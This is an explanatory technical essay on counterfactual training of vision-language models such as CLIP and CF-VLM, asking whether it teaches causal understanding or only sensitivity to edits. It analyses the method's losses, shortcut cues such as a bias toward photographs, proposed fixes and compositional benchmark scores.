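# What counterfactual training teaches vision-language models: causal understanding or sensitivity to edits

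## What does "causal understanding" mean for a model that matches images and words?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that works with both images and text. Some score how well a text fits an image, and others write answers to questions about an image. They learn from huge collections of pictures and words, picking up whatever regularities those contain, useful or not. This can lead to a well-known kind of mistake. When asked how many legs a bird has in a picture edited to give it three, a model may well answer two, because birds usually have two.

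In counterfactual training, researchers change a single element of an image or text so that the right caption or answer changes too, then train the model on both versions. Some of them say that this gives the model causal understanding. That claim is hard to judge without first settling what "causal" means for a system that matches images and words, because people in the field use the word in at least three different ways.

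### Scoring matches and writing answers

The best-known scoring model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe how it works. One neural network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another, the text encoder, turns a text into a list of the same length. Each list is an embedding. CLIP scales both embeddings to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products:

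S(I, T) = e_I · e_T

Here e_I is the embedding of image I and e_T is the embedding of text T. The result is the similarity score, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a better match.

CLIP's training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by comparing right pairings of images and texts with wrong ones. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet and trained the model on them in batches. A batch of N pairs gives N × N possible pairings, of which N are right. Training adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the scores of the N right pairings and lower the scores of the other N² − N. With their batch size of 32,768, each batch gives more than a billion pairings. Most of the wrong ones are obviously wrong, such as a photo of a bridge paired with a text about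 soup, so a model can do well by recognising the main objects, without registering who is doing what to whom.

Models that write answers contain a language model. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers either attach an image encoder to a language model already trained on text, or train on text and images mixed together. Either way, the model learns a great deal from what people have written, such as that chickens have two legs. It can also respond to questions about things the picture does not show, such as what would happen next. A scoring model can only rank the texts someone supplies, which makes its knowledge of causes much harder to probe.

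Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model of either kind on a smaller, specially chosen set of examples. Counterfactual training is usually a form of fine-tuning.

### Shortcuts and edited pairs

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but performed at chance when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned position. The training data did not single out shape as the intended rule, since position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) fitted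 the examples just as well.

With the three-legged bird, the shortcut is to answer from the species. Vo and colleagues describe models that reason, in effect, that the picture shows a chicken and so there must be two legs. This "two" is usually called the prior answer, meaning the answer a model would expect from its training without looking at the image. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, distinguish two routes to a leg count. A model can recognise a peacock and recall how many legs peacocks have, or it can find the legs in the picture and count them. Both routes lead to "two" on an ordinary peacock and give different answers only when the peacock has three legs, so accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show which route a model takes.

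This is why researchers are interested in edited pairs. If a photo of a red apple has the caption "a red apple" and someone recolours the apple green, the caption no longer fits, but the table, the light and the apple's shape stay the same. The original and the edited version form an edited pair, often called a "counterfactual pair" in the literature. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) explain that any cue that merely goes along with the right answer is identical in both versions, so a model that relies only on such cues must get at least one of them wrong. This is the best reason to expect something from counterfactual training, but it assumes that the edit changes nothing else. Feder and colleagues warn that edits can introduce new shortcuts. For example, if an image editor left a faint smear on every green apple, a model could learn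 to detect the smear instead of the colour.

### Pearl's three levels

The standard account of what causal questions require comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Hoang and Hasan (2026) wrote image questions for each level in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, and one of their photographs, of a beach with umbrellas, can illustrate all three.

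Association, the lowest level, covers what we can infer from what we see. Pearl writes it as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. In the beach example, a question at this level is "What colour is the leftmost umbrella?"

Intervention concerns what happens if someone or something changes the situation. The notation P(y | do(x), z) means the probability of y if we set X to x and then observe z. For the beach, Hoang and Hasan ask what a strong wind from the mountains would do to the umbrellas.

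A counterfactual question is about how something that happened would have gone under different conditions. Pearl writes the probability as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. In the beach example, the counterfactual question is how the scene would have differed had it been a holiday weekend.

Pearl's main point is that information from one level can answer questions at that level or lower, but never higher. A shop's sales records don't show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices. A drug trial can establish the drug's average effect, but not how one patient who took the drug and recovered would have fared without it.

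It is easiest to see what a counterfactual question adds by looking at video. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers video recorded from a car. Suppose the car went straight, and we want the video that would have resulted had it turned, with everyone else on the road moving as they actually did. We could predict this from the footage before the turn plus the new action, but we would then ignore what the rest of the recording reveals, perhaps that a cyclist was about to swerve. The proper procedure is to infer from the whole recording what the world was like on that occasion (abduction), change the action, and then work out the result. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) adds that without abduction, a question phrased as a counterfactual is only a question about intervention. By that standard, the holiday-weekend question is a rather weak example of a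 counterfactual, because anyone who knows that holidays fill beaches can answer it without inferring anything hidden about that beach on that day.

### Three things "causal" can mean

Suppose a picture shows a player in a back yard hitting a ball with a bat, with the caption "the player hits the ball". An editor alters the picture so that the bat misses. In *CF-VLM*, a counterfactual training method, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) use this change from a hit to a miss as an example of adjusting a "key causal relationship".

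"Causal" can mean that the contact between bat and ball decides whether the caption is true. This fits the way many philosophers, most notably David Lewis, have explained causes: if the cause had been absent, the effect would have been absent too. But Lewis also required cause and effect to be distinct events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates why. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", yet writing "rr" was part of writing "Larry" and did not cause it. Similarly, contact causes the ball to fly off, but it does not cause "the player hits the ball" to be true in that sense, because contact is what the sentence describes. The same goes for the apple and its redness. A model could get these matters of meaning right for every caption without having learned that apples redden as they ripen.

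Zhang and colleagues define "causal decision points" as the "critical attributes or relations that determine whether a visual-textual pair truly matches". Training a model on these is sensible, but it is less clear that they should be called "causal". Zhang and colleagues go on to describe the resulting skill as causal reasoning.

In a second sense, "causal" refers to whether the contact in the picture causes the model's output. This is easier to study than most causal questions. In most causal research, nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But here, as Feder and colleagues note, the causal system under study is the predictor itself, so we can run it on both pictures. Suppose the similarity score for "the player hits the ball" is 0.30 on the original and 0.21 after the edit. Something in the edit caused the drop, but we can't tell from a single pair whether it was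 the missing contact or a blur where the editing tool redrew the ball. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) had this sense in mind in *Towards Causal VQA* (visual question answering). They wanted answers to rest on the relevant evidence in the image, not on whatever tends to appear alongside it.

Finally, a model might know what causes what in the scene. It would know that the bat sends the ball back the way it came, and that if the bat had missed, the ball would have carried on and hit the fence behind the player. The captions mention neither the fence nor the ball's path, so a lower score for a false caption is not evidence of this knowledge, though it doesn't rule it out. The model might still learn this in training, because the best way to tell hits from misses across thousands of varied pictures may be to learn how balls and bodies move after contact. Testing that would require asking the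 model about things the captions leave out, such as whether the ball would have hit the fence.

The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion. Suppose a picture shows a batter hitting a ball and a friend at the far end of the yard running back to catch it. In Pearl's sense, a counterfactual picture in which the bat missed must also show the consequences of the miss, so the friend would not be running. An edit that only moves the ball leaves him running. Feder and colleagues observe that automated rewriting of text is generally not based on a formal analysis of how the data came about. Image edits that change one element and keep the rest fixed have the same limitation, so they produce useful contrasts but not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

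### Sensitivity, selectivity and causal reasoning

Counterfactual training might teach a model sensitivity, selectivity or causal reasoning. A model has *sensitivity* if its output changes when someone edits an element that determines the right answer. It has *selectivity* if its output also stays the same when someone edits an element that does not. *Causal reasoning* is working out what would follow, or would have followed, in the depicted scene if something in it were different.

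Testing for sensitivity only requires running the model on an original input and an edited version of it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen-3B, showed little sensitivity when images were edited to change the number of objects. It had counted correctly in 138 ordinary images, but it gave the same count for 131 of them after the edit.

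To show selectivity, researchers also need edits that should make no difference. A model that always gives the same output would pass every test of this kind, so they have to run both kinds of edit on the same model. In visual question answering, Agarwal and colleagues removed a person from a photo and asked for the colour of the surfboard, which should stay the same. They also removed one of several objects that the question asked the model to count, so that the answer should fall by one. The three models they tested changed their answers after 6.5 to 17.9 percent of the irrelevant removals. After the relevant removals, the answer failed to fall by one about 80 percent of the time. Faulty edits may explain some of the unwanted changes, since all three human checkers agreed that the old answer still held for only 91 percent of a sample, but the counting failures are far too common to be explained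 this way.

The same test works on captions. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compares the original caption with a hard negative, a slightly changed caption that no longer matches the image, and a hard positive, a slightly changed caption that still does. The score should drop for the hard negative and stay about level for the hard positive. For a picture with brown grass, CLIP gave "brown grass" 0.236, "blue grass" 0.240 and "chestnut grass" 0.249, so it ranked the false caption above the original. A version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on hard negatives gave 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. It correctly ranked "blue grass" below "brown grass", but it ranked "chestnut grass" lower still. This is only one picture, chosen as an illustration, but it clearly shows sensitivity without selectivity, since the fine-tuned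 model's score dropped both when the new wording changed the meaning and when it didn't.

With images there is the added worry that a model reacts to traces of the editing tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, has a neat way of dealing with it. He erases a lesion from a medical scan, and in a second copy he leaves the lesion alone and uses the same tool to paint over a patch of the same shape somewhere else. Then he subtracts:

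ESG = P(absent or refer | lesion erased) − P(absent or refer | other patch erased)

"Absent or refer" means that the model reports no lesion or passes the case to a doctor. ESG, the evidence sensitivity gap, measures what this report calls selectivity. A model scores zero if it reacts to every edit or to none. Nine leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.27 and 0.47, which shows some selectivity but is far below 1. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the tool probably did not remove every sign of disease. Physicians who read the erased scans still reported a finding in 54.7 percent of their readings.

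Causal reasoning requires different evidence. The model must correctly answer questions about consequences that the picture does not show. Fluent talk about causes is not enough, since a language model can produce it from text alone. For example, any model that has read about baseball can say that when a batter misses, the ball ends up in the catcher's glove. The test must therefore use a case where the usual answer is wrong, which is why the yard has a fence directly behind the player, where a catcher would normally crouch.

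The table gives invented outputs for four models on this picture.

| Picture and question | Right answer | Prior answer only | Sensitivity only | Sensitivity and selectivity | Causal reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: does the player hit the ball? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bat now misses: does the player hit the ball? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Blue shirt now green, bat still hits: does the player hit the ball? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
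| Original: had the bat missed this ball, what would the ball have struck? | The fence | The catcher's glove | The catcher's glove | The catcher's glove | The fence |

The model with sensitivity alone would score very well on any test that used only the top two rows. The shirt example reveals that it answers "no" whenever the picture has been edited. The model that also has selectivity correctly identifies whether the bat touches the ball every time, and it would pass a control like Gurram's. But it can answer the last row only from what usually happens in baseball.

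One correct answer of "fence" would not prove much, since a model might just name the nearest large object. A better test would replace the fence with a window and ask both questions again. The answer about whether the player hits the ball should stay the same, because that does not depend on the window, but the answer about the miss should change from "fence" to "window."

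## How does training on edited image-text pairs work, and what do its losses reward?

A model's loss largely determines which of these abilities it acquires. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from what its developers asked for. Training adjusts the model to lower this number, and it can do so in ways the developers didn't intend. Zhang and colleagues presented CF-VLM at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It is a good case to examine because they make the causal claim explicitly and write out their losses.

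Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier methods teach a model only whether an image and a text match. They want it to learn *why* a pair matches, by finding the "causal decision points" that determine the match. In the conference abstract, they describe one training objective as sharpening "the model's sensitivity to minimal but critical causal edits". Sensitivity is a much more modest goal than causal reasoning, and we can check whether the losses reward it.

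### From changed captions to changed pictures

Researchers began with captions because words are easier to edit than pictures. According to Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, NegCLIP was the first method to use hard negatives for this purpose. It swaps words or phrases within a caption and trains the model to score the changed caption below the original. *TripletCLIP* (Patel, Kusumba and colleagues, 2024) added new images. A language model wrote a changed caption for each original image, and an image generator drew a new scene from that caption, so the two pictures could differ in far more than the caption did. *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) kept its images closer to the originals. For changes of object or attribute, it used the image generator SDXL to repaint only the relevant part of a photograph. An automatic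 check then rejected 75 percent of all the synthesised images.

### How CF-VLM makes its edited pairs

Zhang and colleagues start with photographs and captions from two public web collections, one of 8.6 million pairs and the other of 2.6 million. They instruct a large language model to change exactly one element of a caption. The element can be an attribute, which they interpret broadly to include colour, material, position, facial expression and even the kind of object. It can also be an action or its outcome, in which case they prompt the model to find a link between cause and effect and invert it.

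The prompt includes an example in which a young woman with a racket hits a ball and the ball flies outward. One sample rewrite makes her old, another makes her transparent, and in a third she misses and the ball drops to the ground.

The third rewrite is the best support for calling the method causal. It changes the action and states a consequence, so a matching picture would show what follows from a miss. But the consequence is only the language model's guess, and a ball that someone has just missed normally flies past them before it drops.

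SDXL, a diffusion model, then makes a picture for each new caption by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a picture fitting the text remains. Zhang and colleagues use masks and other controls to limit the change to the chosen element. The resulting dataset has about 2 million generated images, with four changed captions and four changed pictures for each original.

Training uses the changed pictures in two ways. A *complete scenario* pairs a changed picture with a caption changed to match, such as a picture of a green apple with the caption "a green apple". A *minimally edited image* keeps the original caption, which is now false, so the picture of the green apple is captioned "a red apple".

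The paper's main text names Qwen2-72B as the language model and gives one edited example per original, while an appendix names LLaMA-3-70B and gives four. Neither conflict matters much here. More awkwardly, the description of the experiments refers to a "symmetric triplet contrastive loss", which is not the combination of losses that Zhang and colleagues define earlier. The analysis below uses those earlier definitions.

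### The three losses

The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = α · L_align + β · L_csd + γ · L_fcd

Zhang and colleagues set the weights α, β and γ to 1, 0.45 and 0.55.

L_align, the alignment loss, is essentially CLIP's original contrastive loss. Its job is to stop the model from forgetting how to match ordinary images and captions. For a batch of N original pairs it is:

L_align = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(S(I_i, T_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(S(I_i, T_j)/τ) ) + log( exp(S(I_i, T_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(S(I_j, T_i)/τ) ) ]

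I_i and T_i are the image and caption of pair i, S is the similarity score, and j runs over all N pairs in the batch. The temperature τ, which starts at 0.07, sets how much small differences in score matter. The left-hand fraction is the share assigned to the matching caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the share assigned to the matching image for caption i, out of all the images in the batch. The loss approaches zero as both shares approach 1.

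L_csd, the scenario discrimination loss, compares an original pair with K complete scenarios made from it:

L_csd = (1/K) Σ_k max(0, S(I′_k, T′_k) − S(I_a, T_a) + m₁)

I_a and T_a are the original image and caption, and I′_k and T′_k are the k-th edited image and caption. The margin m₁ is 0.25. This hinge loss is zero when the original pair outscores the edited pair by at least the margin, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

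L_fcd, the fine-grained discrimination loss, keeps the caption fixed and changes only the picture:

L_fcd = max(0, max_j S(I″_j, T_a) − S(I_a, T_a) + m₂)

I″_j is the j-th of J minimally edited images, and the margin m₂ is 0.30. The inner maximum selects the edited image that scores highest with the original caption, which is the hardest one for the model to reject.

Suppose a photograph of a red apple scores 0.32 with "a red apple". SDXL makes two changed pictures, a green apple and a red pear. With their own captions they score 0.31 and 0.29, and with "a red apple" they score 0.27 and 0.22. These numbers are invented, but they are in CLIP's usual range. Then:

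L_csd = ½ [(0.31 − 0.32 + 0.25) + (0.29 − 0.32 + 0.25)] = ½ (0.24 + 0.22) = 0.23

L_fcd = 0.27 − 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.25

Both losses are large even though the model already ranks everything correctly, because the margins they require are very wide compared with the differences between CLIP's scores. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, CLIP's scores for "brown grass" and "blue grass" differed by 0.004.

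### A penalty for correct matches

The fine-grained loss is well suited to teaching sensitivity. It pairs the same caption with two pictures that ideally differ only in the apple's colour, so a model that registers the colour can bring the loss to zero. It doesn't teach selectivity, because none of the three losses uses an edited picture for which the original caption is still true.

The scenario loss is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues want to keep the factual scene distinct from its "parallel realities", so the loss penalizes the model for scoring an edited pair as high as the original. But a picture of a green apple matches the caption "a green apple" just as well as the original picture matches its own caption, so its similarity score should be just as high. Generated pictures might deserve lower scores on average because they often fail to show what their captions describe, as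 the high rejection rate in VisMin suggests, but the loss applies the same margin even when the picture is accurate.

Another problem arises if the same edit occurs in both directions. Suppose another example in the data starts with a photograph of a green apple, which SDXL has turned red. Let r be the score of a red apple with "a red apple", and g the score of a green apple with "a green apple". If scores depend only on what the pictures show and the captions describe, the first example requires r ≥ g + 0.25 and the reversed one requires g ≥ r + 0.25. Both can't be true, and the two scenario losses always add up to at least 0.50. To get below that, the model has to use something other than the content, and the obvious candidate is which picture is a photograph.

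The prompt encourages "imaginative or creative" rewrites, such as the transparent woman. When most edits turn ordinary scenes into unusual ones, a model could also lower the loss by giving unusual scenes lower scores, even when the captions describe them correctly. This would strengthen the model's tendency to give the prior answer, which counterfactual training is meant to weaken.

The scenario loss also weakens the strongest argument for calling the training causal. The caption in which the ball drops after a miss appears only in a complete scenario, and no loss rewards the model for scoring a complete scenario highly. The model may still learn something about missed balls, but the losses do not directly reward it for connecting a miss with its consequences.

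### A bonus for photographs

Now consider a model that ignores the edited element altogether. It gives every picture in the apple example the same content score s, whichever caption comes with it, but adds a constant bonus b whenever the picture is a photograph. In CF-VLM the originals come from the web and SDXL makes all the edited pictures, so the original pair scores s + b and every edited picture scores s. The hinge losses become:

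L_csd = max(0, s − (s + b) + 0.25) = max(0, 0.25 − b)

L_fcd = max(0, s − (s + b) + 0.30) = max(0, 0.30 − b)

With a bonus of 0.30, both are zero, and the model has made no use of the apple's colour.

The alignment loss does not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues define it only on original pairs, so if the originals are all photographs, every score in it contains the same bonus b. Since exp((s + b)/τ) equals exp(b/τ) · exp(s/τ), the factor exp(b/τ) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the bonus doesn't change the loss. If the batch also included edited pictures with their own captions as correct matches, the bonus would make some of those matches harder to get right.

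A model can come very close to adding a constant to its similarity scores, even though they are cosines between embeddings of length one. Suppose one entry in each image embedding records the picture's source, with a value of 0.387 for photographs and −0.387 for generated images, and the same entry is 0.387 in every text embedding. Multiplying the two entries adds 0.15 to the score for photographs and subtracts 0.15 for generated images, a gap of 0.30. The other entries must shrink to keep the length at one, which multiplies the content score by 0.85. A lower temperature makes up for that in the alignment loss, and the temperature is learnable in some of the CLIP versions.

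The table compares this model, starting from a content score of 0.32, with an ideal one that detects colour and is unaffected by a picture's source. The scores are again invented.

| Picture and caption | Registers colour, ignores source | Ignores colour, favours photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a red apple, "a red apple" | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| SDXL's green apple, "a green apple" | 0.60 | 0.12 |
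| SDXL's green apple, "a red apple" | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| SDXL's red apple, "a red apple" | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Scenario loss | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fine-grained loss | 0 | 0 |

On these two losses, the colour-blind model does better than the ideal one. (SDXL's red apple does not enter either loss, since CF-VLM includes no such picture.)

The losses permit a photograph bonus, but that does not show that the trained CF-VLM model has one. There is some reason to think that it learned more than that, because Zhang and colleagues report gains on benchmarks in which the model chooses between two captions for one picture, and a bonus would raise both captions' scores equally. The model quite possibly learned both the bonus and attributes such as colour. For example, a bonus of 0.20 would leave only 0.10 of the fine-grained margin for colour to supply. Once the hinge loss for an example reaches zero, that example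 stops contributing to training, so whatever the model learns fastest can limit what else it learns.

### Would a model pick up the cue?

CLIP can tell photographs from generated images. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) describes a simple detector that uses CLIP's image features and works across many generators after only a few examples, which need not come from the generator under test. Other detectors generalise less well. In *DGS-Net* (2025), a baseline version recognised 100 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 54.1 percent of those from Midjourney. This difference in generalisation hardly matters for the photograph bonus, because a model trained on CF-VLM's data has only one generator to recognise and about 2 million of its images to learn from.

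Confining an edit to one part of the picture may not remove the cue. Generators like SDXL work on a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder produces and later turns back into pixels. As *DinoLizer* (2025) explains, the autoencoder introduces artefacts, so areas the edit was supposed to leave alone may carry traces too.

Similarity scores can also depend on whether an image is real or generated. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) reports that text-image search models tend to rank generated images above real ones with similar content, and that training on a mixture of the two makes this worse. Because this bias favours generated images, CF-VLM's training might have had to reverse it before it could produce a bonus for photographs. Still, it suggests that an image's source can affect its score without anyone intending it. In image classification, *From Fake to Real* (2023) also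 finds that adding synthetic images to a real dataset biases a model towards the differences between real and synthetic images.

Patel and colleagues ran the experiment closest to CF-VLM's fine-grained loss while developing TripletCLIP. They trained a model in which generated pictures appeared only as wrong answers, so favouring photographs would have lowered the loss. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which the model picks the right caption from two, it scored 56.3 percent. The same model scored 54.1 percent without hard negatives, and one trained with changed captions instead of changed pictures scored 61.7 percent. Patel and colleagues suspect that low-level information in images makes them hard to use as negatives. The smaller gain from changed pictures would be expected if the model had learned to spot generated pictures, but it is weak evidence, since a test that compares captions favours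 training that compares captions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that synthetic examples may introduce biases. They also find that training on 10,000 of their edited pairs gives nearly the same benchmark scores as training on a set of the same size based on pictures edited in Photoshop. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of SDXL's edits, but it doesn't rule out the bonus, because the Photoshop set also pairs untouched originals with edited pictures. A preference for untouched pictures would not show up in the benchmark scores anyway.

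In that appendix, Zhang and colleagues report an average CLIP image-text similarity of 0.92 for their own pairs and 0.95 for the Photoshop ones, far above CLIP's usual range. They may have rescaled the scores, but they do not say so. More importantly, none of their comparisons includes originals that SDXL has redrawn without an edit, a control that would reveal a photograph bonus.

### Making the shortcut useless

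Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, warn of the same danger in training models that write answers. If a loss always favours the original image, a model may learn to reject edited images by their visual style. They therefore use each pair in both directions, so that the original image should be the better match for the original text and the edited image the better match for the edited text.

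Applying this hinge loss to CF-VLM's similarity scores with a margin of 0.30 would give a colour-blind model a loss of 0.30 − b in one direction and 0.30 + b in the other, where b is the model's bonus for photographs. The total is 0.60 for any bonus up to 0.30 and higher for a larger one, so favouring photographs doesn't reduce the loss. Wu and colleagues use a smooth curve instead of a hinge, but the bonus doesn't reduce the loss there either.

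*A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) achieves a similar balance by comparing every image in a set with every caption in it, and counting each generated image as a correct match for its own caption. A quarter of the generated data consists of pictures regenerated with the subjects unchanged, which weakens the link between a picture being generated and its content being different.

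A symmetrical loss still leaves a subtler shortcut open, because a model may be able to recognise edited captions as well as generated images. Suppose it adds 0.15 to a pair's score when the image and caption are both originals or both edited, and subtracts 0.15 otherwise. It then satisfies both directions of the loss with a margin of 0.30, again without registering the apple's colour. This shortcut requires only some sign that a caption has been rewritten, and a language model that produces phrases such as "transparent woman" might well leave one.

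TripletCLIP's loss rewards matching photographs with their original captions and generated pictures with the changed ones, so the model may have learned to match pictures and captions by source. Patel and colleagues tested it on 50,000 examples of the kind they had generated for training. It chose the right caption for both pictures in 92.3 percent of cases, compared with 52.7 percent for ordinary CLIP training. They attribute part of this improvement to "spurious correlations" in the data, without saying which. Matching by source is a plausible one. A model trained with the changed captions as negatives, but without the generated pictures, scored 36.5 percent, lower than ordinary CLIP training. This would happen if the model had learned to mark down changed captions regardless of the picture.

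Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, make both shortcuts harder to use. They show the model the original and edited images together and tell it to answer about the first or the second. The loss compares two answers to the same images and instruction, so a general preference for photographs can't help. They edit the original image locally to preserve its style, arguing that neural networks tend to rely on easy cues such as overall appearance. The edited answer keeps the original wording except for the changed detail, which leaves fewer signs of rewriting.

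Peleg and colleagues instead use only real photographs. They put two side by side, join their captions, and swap a word between the captions to make a false one. They fine-tune only the text encoder. Without generated pictures in the training data, the model can't learn to favor photographs over them. But it also never trains on two versions of the same picture that differ in one element, which was the reason for using edited pairs.

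The most direct way to fix CF-VLM would be to regenerate the original images. SDXL would repaint the red apple as a red apple, using the same mask and number of steps as for the green one. The repainted image would replace the photograph in the fine-grained loss, while the alignment loss could keep using photographs. A colour-blind model would then have a fine-grained loss of 0.30 however much it favoured photographs. The scenario loss would also need replacing, because it penalises correct matches and regeneration wouldn't change that. A better term would reward the model for matching the green apple with "a green apple".

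Researchers already do something similar to train detectors for generated images, which should learn a generator's traces and ignore what the picture shows. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a method that passes real images through a generator's autoencoder, so that the real and fake versions have the same content and size. In counterfactual training, the traces should instead match while the content differs, so the originals would have to go through the whole editing process, including the diffusion steps.

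Regenerated originals could also be used to test the existing CF-VLM model without retraining. If, with the caption "a red apple", SDXL's red apple scored about as high as the photograph and its green apple scored much lower, the model would be responding to colour. If both of SDXL's apples scored equally low, it would be responding to signs that SDXL generated the image.

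## Do higher scores on compositional benchmarks show causal understanding?

CF-VLM's losses leave room for shortcuts, but a model can still learn something useful from them. Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from three compositional benchmarks, which test whether a model can tell apart captions or answers that differ in one object, attribute or relation. Scores rose on all three, sometimes by a lot. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of better causal reasoning, but whether it is depends on what a model has to do to score well.

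### What the benchmarks contain

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). In a relation item, the model gets an image of a horse grazing and has to score "the horse is eating the grass" above "the grass is eating the horse". In an attribution item, it has to score "the crouched cat and the open door" above "the open cat and the crouched door". There are about 53,000 items of these two kinds, and guessing gets half right. ARO also has a third kind, in which the model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, but CF-VLM's results don't include it.

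*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests objects, attributes and relations separately. It replaces one part of a true description to make a false one, so chance accuracy is again 50 percent. Some of the false descriptions are very odd, such as "Sheep is hardwood" and "The bush speaking in the garden".

The newest of the three is ConMe, which Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built by having OpenAI's GPT-4V write questions about 919 photographs. One question is about what a person is wearing around the neck and lower face, and the options are a scarf and goggles. Chance on ConMe is also 50 percent. GPT-4V was given four weaker models' descriptions of each picture so it could write questions about details they had missed. Huang and colleagues then removed every question that all four models answered correctly, leaving 24,347. They found errors in about 20 percent of the questions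 they checked by hand, but seven models averaged almost the same on 1,000 verified questions as on the full set.

All these items concern what the picture shows. None requires working out what would happen if the horse were tethered out of reach of the grass, so a model could get a perfect score without any causal reasoning. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe ConMe as a test of "causal reasoning and structural understanding". The benchmarks don't test selectivity either. In ARO and VL-CheckList, the right caption is always the original, so a model is not penalized for scoring every altered caption lower, including those that are still true.

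That leaves sensitivity, and even here the test is partial. The picture stays the same within each item and only the words change.

### CF-VLM's scores

Zhang and colleagues applied their training to CLIP and to Qwen-VL, a model that writes answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Ordinary fine-tuning" trains on the original pairs with only the alignment loss.

| Model and training | ConMe | ARO | VL-CheckList |
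|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 49.7 | 60.8 | 71.3 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 54.4 | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| CLIP, CF-VLM | 59.1 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Qwen-VL, no fine-tuning | 79.5 | 79.9 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen-VL, text negatives | 84.1 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| Qwen-VL, CF-VLM | 87.6 | 93.2 | 90.6 |

CF-VLM training raises CLIP's score much more on ARO than on ConMe, where it stays close to chance, going from 54.4 to 59.1 percent. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions reliably and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2. Under this assumption, training doubles k on ConMe from about 9 to about 18 percent, but CLIP still picks at random on about four out of five questions.

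Qwen-VL improved less on ARO and VL-CheckList, where it had less room to improve. Its 5.0-point gain on ConMe amounts to about 1,200 more correct answers. Training with text negatives produced 1.5 of those points, but these negatives were crude. They were captions taken at random from the same batch or, in some experiments, simple negations. We therefore can't tell how much Qwen-VL would have improved with carefully edited captions alone. A third model, LLaVA-1.5, gained about three points on each benchmark over ordinary fine-tuning.

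Zhang and colleagues also tested for hallucination, here meaning descriptions of things that are not in the picture. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, CF-VLM beat ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-VL by 0.5 to 1.2 points, a gain they call marginal. On MME, a broader benchmark, the largest gains were 2.0 points for colour and 1.4 for position. These gains are small, but neither test involves choosing between two nearly identical captions.

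### Which parts of the training matter

Zhang and colleagues retrained CLIP with parts of the method missing to find out where the gains came from. It scored 55.9 percent on ConMe and 78.7 on ARO with edited captions only, and 56.1 and 78.3 with edited pictures only. Either kind of edit helps, and using both helps more than the sum of their separate gains. The scores give no sign that edited pictures help more than edited captions, which are much easier to make.

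They also removed each loss in turn and measured the effect on ConMe:

| Losses used | ConMe accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 59.1 |
| Without the fine-grained loss | 57.9 |
| Without the scenario loss | 58.0 |
| Without the alignment loss | 57.3 |
| Alignment loss only | 56.2 |

The fine-grained loss, which Zhang and colleagues call the core of the method's causal understanding, accounts for 1.2 points. The alignment loss, which is ordinary CLIP training, accounts for 1.8. Differences this small are hard to interpret. With so many questions, chance variation in which ones the benchmark includes would be roughly 0.3 points, or somewhat more because many questions share a photograph. Variation between training runs could matter more. Zhang and colleagues average over three runs, but their tables don't show how much the runs differed.

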